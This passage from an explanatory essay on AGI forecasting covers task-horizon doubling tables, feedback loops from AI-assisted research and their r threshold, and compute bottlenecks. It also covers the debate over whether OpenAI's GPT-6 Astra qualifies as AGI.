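The forecaster must also decide whether later doublings will be harder, which is again the question of research productivity. The AI Futures Project, which publishes the updates, includes a setting for this in its forecasting model. If each doubling needs more progress than the last, the trend slows unless research speeds up. Later doublings might be harder because longer tasks leave more room for mistakes, or easier if a system that can plan and correct itself over a month needs little more to do so over a year. In this simplified version, the first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 10% more or 10% less time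 than the one before.

| Time needed for each further doubling | Months from 16 hours to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 21 |
| The same | 28 |
| 10% more than the last | 38 |

The small difference in difficulty has a much larger effect later. In the first row, the doubling times add up to at most 40 months however many doublings there are, so the horizon would become infinite within that time. In the last row, the total has no such limit.

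These forecasts use evidence that Davidson deliberately left out, so they are better informed than his about the next few years. But he would abandon his method only if forecasters could measure both how fast AI is progressing and how far it is from AGI. They can measure the speed, at least on tasks that are easy to score, but not yet the distance, because nobody has shown that a horizon of 2,000 hours, or any other number, amounts to AGI. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI needs a horizon of a month or a century still has to spread probability over many doublings of task length, as Davidson did over doublings of research effort.

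### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which complicates any forecast based on researcher-years. Suppose effective research (R), which includes the contribution of AI, grows eightfold while human researcher-years only double. If each doubling of R has a 10% chance of producing AGI, the total chance over the three doublings is about 27%. Because headcount no longer measures R, someone who counts only people would attribute the whole 27% to a single doubling, even though the chance per doubling of R is still 10%.

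AI that improves AI research can also start a feedback loop. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary program that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the program needs half as much computation, so the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is an r of 1, which is why that value is so prominent in studies of AI software, although it has no special importance if the chance per doubling is constant.

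Real AI systems don't yet replace researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues work with a weaker condition. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or more computation if

r × (increase in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

The index rises 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency. If r is 1, a system that scores one point higher must raise research productivity by about 15%.

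Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, with recent systems, productivity rises 9% for each point on the index. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when such help was not clearly useful. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop has not been strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

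The conclusion depends heavily on the disputed efficiency estimates. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else in the calculation changes, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimate of 9%. With the lowest efficiency estimate, 1.5-fold, the threshold is about 42%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the value of r may also be out of date, because OpenAI says the share of its research computation used by AI coding systems grew 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown much faster than threefold, which would lower r.

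A shortage of computation could also weaken the loop. If experiments are as important as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, a fixed supply of computers cuts their estimates of r to a third, which puts all of them below 1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses one economic formula in which even unlimited superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. It also quotes Epoch as saying that there is no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

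Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to AGI. AI may be most useful for research with results that are quick to check, such as making existing code run faster. Suppose training a model takes two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities of this kind than in broad ones, at least in the near term. A forecaster who applies the equal-chance assumption to efficiency could then count many doublings of A that bring AGI no closer, because they don't add the abilities that are still missing.

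### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and people soon disagreed about whether it was AGI. The newspaper *Expansión* reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026) that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was. One reason for the dispute was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive tasks that people can solve in full. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

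If AGI meant scoring 90% on this test, whether the model qualified would depend on whether the surrounding software counted as part of the system. Davidson's definition would count that software, since it allows any set of programs, but it requires far more than passing one test. Epoch's figures show that Astra's abilities are uneven. It has the highest overall score on the index, but in software engineering, one of the most heavily studied kinds of work, it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Trailing another model doesn't by itself disqualify Astra, because the definition compares AI with people. But this unevenness means that a high average can't settle whether a system meets the definition.

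AGI has turned out to be less like the proof of a theorem than the inference requires. Mathematicians may argue for a while over whether a proof is correct, but they agree on what would count as one. People who disagree about Astra often disagree about what would count as AGI. Each of their definitions may still describe a single event with its own date, and a forecaster can apply the chance per doubling to any one of them. But the forecaster can't validly count the years up to 2026 as failures under a strict definition and then accept success under a loose one.

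The choice of definition matters less the faster research grows. Suppose that meeting the strictest reasonable definition takes 16 times as much cumulative research as meeting the loosest. If cumulative research grows by 11% a year, as Davidson assumed, the strictest definition is met about 27 years after the loosest. If effective research, including the work of AI systems and the computation for experiments, triples every year, the gap is about two and a half years.
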